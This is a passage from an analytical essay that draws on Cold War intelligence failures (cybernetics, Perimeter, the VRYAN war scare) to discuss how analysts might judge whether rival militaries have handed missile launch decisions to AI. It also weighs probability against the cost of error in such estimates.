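| Cybernetics | Party declarations, scientific journals, conferences | Some officials feared a serious threat; the CIA's study was more cautious | No national network; army computers did calculations for officers |
| Perimeter | Two missile launches 40 minutes apart | Not public | A system for relaying launch orders by rocket, with a disputed automatic trigger |
| VRYAN and the war scare | Alerts, exercises, orders to look for signs of attack | Soviet leaders did not fear an imminent attack | A computer model that warned of growing weakness, and good evidence of real fear |

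Mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary thinks as one does, most clearly affected judgement of the war scare. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets could fear an American nuclear attack, because he knew the idea was preposterous. He was right about American intentions, but the Soviets did not know them as he did. The KGB made the same mistake when it assumed that a superior United States would be tempted to strike first. Soviet military doctrine stressed the advantage of launching a massive strike first, and the May 1984 estimate mentioned that the Soviets might be projecting this onto the Americans.

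The same habit could lead people to underestimate or overestimate how much a rival has delegated to AI. An American general who would never let software release a missile may find it absurd that a Chinese general would. A Chinese analyst whose superiors distrust their officers may assume that American leaders distrust theirs too, and bought Maven to replace them.

American analysts also made the mistake of inferring Soviet intentions from equipment counts. The BDM study found that they misunderstood how the Soviet Union decided what to build, and so took its growing arsenal as a sign of aggressive plans. Arms manufacturers had so much influence that they delivered more missiles than the armed forces asked for, and officials resisted cuts because they would put people out of work. Yet at a command exercise in 1972, Leonid Brezhnev reportedly trembled when asked to press a button, and checked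 with his defence minister that it was only an exercise.

Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not entirely persuaded that the manufacturers had mattered so much, according to Burr and Savranskaya. Soviet interviewees also admitted that their leaders had wanted nuclear superiority, so the analysts were partly right. But a count of missiles could not show how reluctant the Soviet leader was to launch them. A count of AI contracts has the same weakness, and a well-connected software company may be able to sell a ministry more automation than its generals want.

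The analysts of 1984 also explained each Soviet measure separately, writing that each had a military or political purpose "sufficient to explain it". This approach can miss a strong pattern, because several measures that are each weak evidence of fear can together be strong evidence if they are independent. The Soviet measures probably were not independent, since a general programme to improve readiness could account for several of them. But the analysts then needed to compare that programme with fear as an explanation for all the measures together.

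During Able Archer, analysts also had evidence that some Soviet units had raised their readiness, and they apparently made the mistake of assuming that the units they had no information about had not. The equivalent for AI would be to learn that one missile brigade has removed its approval consoles, have no pictures of the other nine, and report that those nine still keep humans in charge.

Finally, the pressure to reach a single firm conclusion hid how weak the evidence was. Hines, who worked among government analysts in the 1980s, recalls that much of the evidence on Soviet intentions was deeply ambiguous, and that both sides of the debate attacked anyone who said so even more vigorously than they attacked each other. Hines himself overstated how ready Moscow was to attack with conventional forces, to counter colleagues who thought it would use nuclear weapons almost casually. He later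 saw others use his argument to portray Soviet generals as reckless warmongers.

Analysts were slow to change their minds once they had committed to a view. In a 1988 estimate they accepted the reports about VRYAN, but this judgement appeared in an annex that very few people were allowed to read. A more widely distributed estimate at the end of that year repeated the old doubts.

### What three cases can't show

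These cases do not provide an error rate, and it isn't clear how to score them. The cybernetics alarm was exaggerated, but the CIA's written study was not. Nobody outside the government knows what analysts concluded about Perimeter. Only the war scare estimates have been officially faulted, by a panel that had information the analysts could not have had in 1984.

The three cases are far from a random sample. Governments investigate frightening episodes and rarely publish studies of routine estimates that proved correct. Routine successes, such as a correct description of how a Soviet air-defence unit used its computers, are therefore likely to be missing, and so are failures that nobody has discovered. Even if the sample were random and all three cases counted as failures, they would be compatible with an error rate anywhere from about 37 to 100 percent, because a service that was wrong 37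 percent of the time would still produce three failures in a row about one time in 20.

Apart from the KGB's judgement of the United States, the three cases also concern only American judgements of the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was secretive and hard to visit, but it kept its major systems for years, so spies and defectors had time to describe them. They may have less time to describe an AI system, because a military can change one in an afternoon.

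In the two cases where the truth became much clearer, the decisive evidence about a machine's role came from people who had worked with it or from documents they had written. Satellite pictures and missile tracking showed what the forces did, but could not show that a score of 45 was being sent to the Politburo, or whether an officer stood between a sensor and a rocket.

### Weighing probability against the cost of error

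The Advisory Board recommended a different kind of estimate for questions on which national survival might depend. Analysts would set out every major explanation of the evidence and weigh each by the rough probability that it is correct and the risk to the country of wrongly rejecting it. The Board did not think that reorganising the intelligence services would have prevented the mistakes of 1984.

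The Board suggested three explanations for the war scare. The Soviets might have been spreading propaganda to weaken support for American weapons. Kremlin factions might have been exaggerating the threat for their own purposes. Or Soviet leaders might really have feared a first strike. The Board did not put numbers on these explanations, but the invented figures below show how the method could have worked. Multiplying the two weights is the simplest way to combine them.

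| Explanation | Probability | Cost of wrongly rejecting it | Probability × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Kremlin power struggle | 30% | 2 | 0.6 |
| Genuine fear of attack | 20% | 50 | 10 |

Propaganda is the most likely of the three explanations, with a probability of one half. Genuine fear is the least likely but matters most for policy. If the Americans wrongly dismissed it, they might hold an exercise that convinced Moscow an attack had begun, whereas wrongly believing in it would probably lead them to do little worse than tone down some exercises.

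The method suits delegation well, because the different degrees of delegation call for different behaviour. Suppose that in a conventional war a commander is considering whether to cut the links between a rival's leaders and its missile batteries. If the batteries need human approval to fire, cutting the links will silence them and save 1,000 lives. If they fire unless someone vetoes it, cutting the links will remove the veto and cost 100,000 lives. The commander should leave the links alone if the probability of the second arrangement, p, satisfies:

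100,000 × p > 1,000 × (1 − p)

This holds whenever p is above about 1 percent, so his decision is the same whether the true figure is 5 percent or 30 percent. Instead of debating the exact figure, analysts would help him more by checking whether the probability could be below 1 percent, though they probably can't get it that low.

The method's weakness is that someone has to decide how bad each mistake would be, and if a mistake is rated bad enough, almost any unlikely danger can dominate the assessment. The KGB reasoned in a rather similar way when it looked for signs of an American nuclear first strike. Its officers thought that missing a real attack would be the worst possible mistake, so they gave great weight to faint signs that one was being prepared, such as a blood drive.

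Considering only the harm of wrongly rejecting an explanation is dangerous, because acting on a false one can also be disastrous. A government that gives heavy weight to the possibility that its rival has automated retaliation might cancel a provocative exercise, which is easy to reverse. It might also consider destroying the automated system before it can malfunction. If the fear is mistaken, cancelling the exercise loses some training, but attacking the system starts a war. Estimates of this kind therefore need to compare the effects of each available action under every explanation, including the harm it would do if the explanation that prompted it is false.

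The Board also endorsed an earlier panel's advice that an estimate should list the future developments that would change its conclusion. Analysts who doubt that a rival has delegated command to AI could write down in advance that they would reconsider if, for example, its batteries kept firing after losing contact with every officer who could approve a strike. This would make it harder for them to explain such an event away. They would also have to choose signs they could observe. In the August 1984 estimate, analysts were confident that they would notice preparations for a major war, but less confident that they could detect the slower economic and military changes that might come first.
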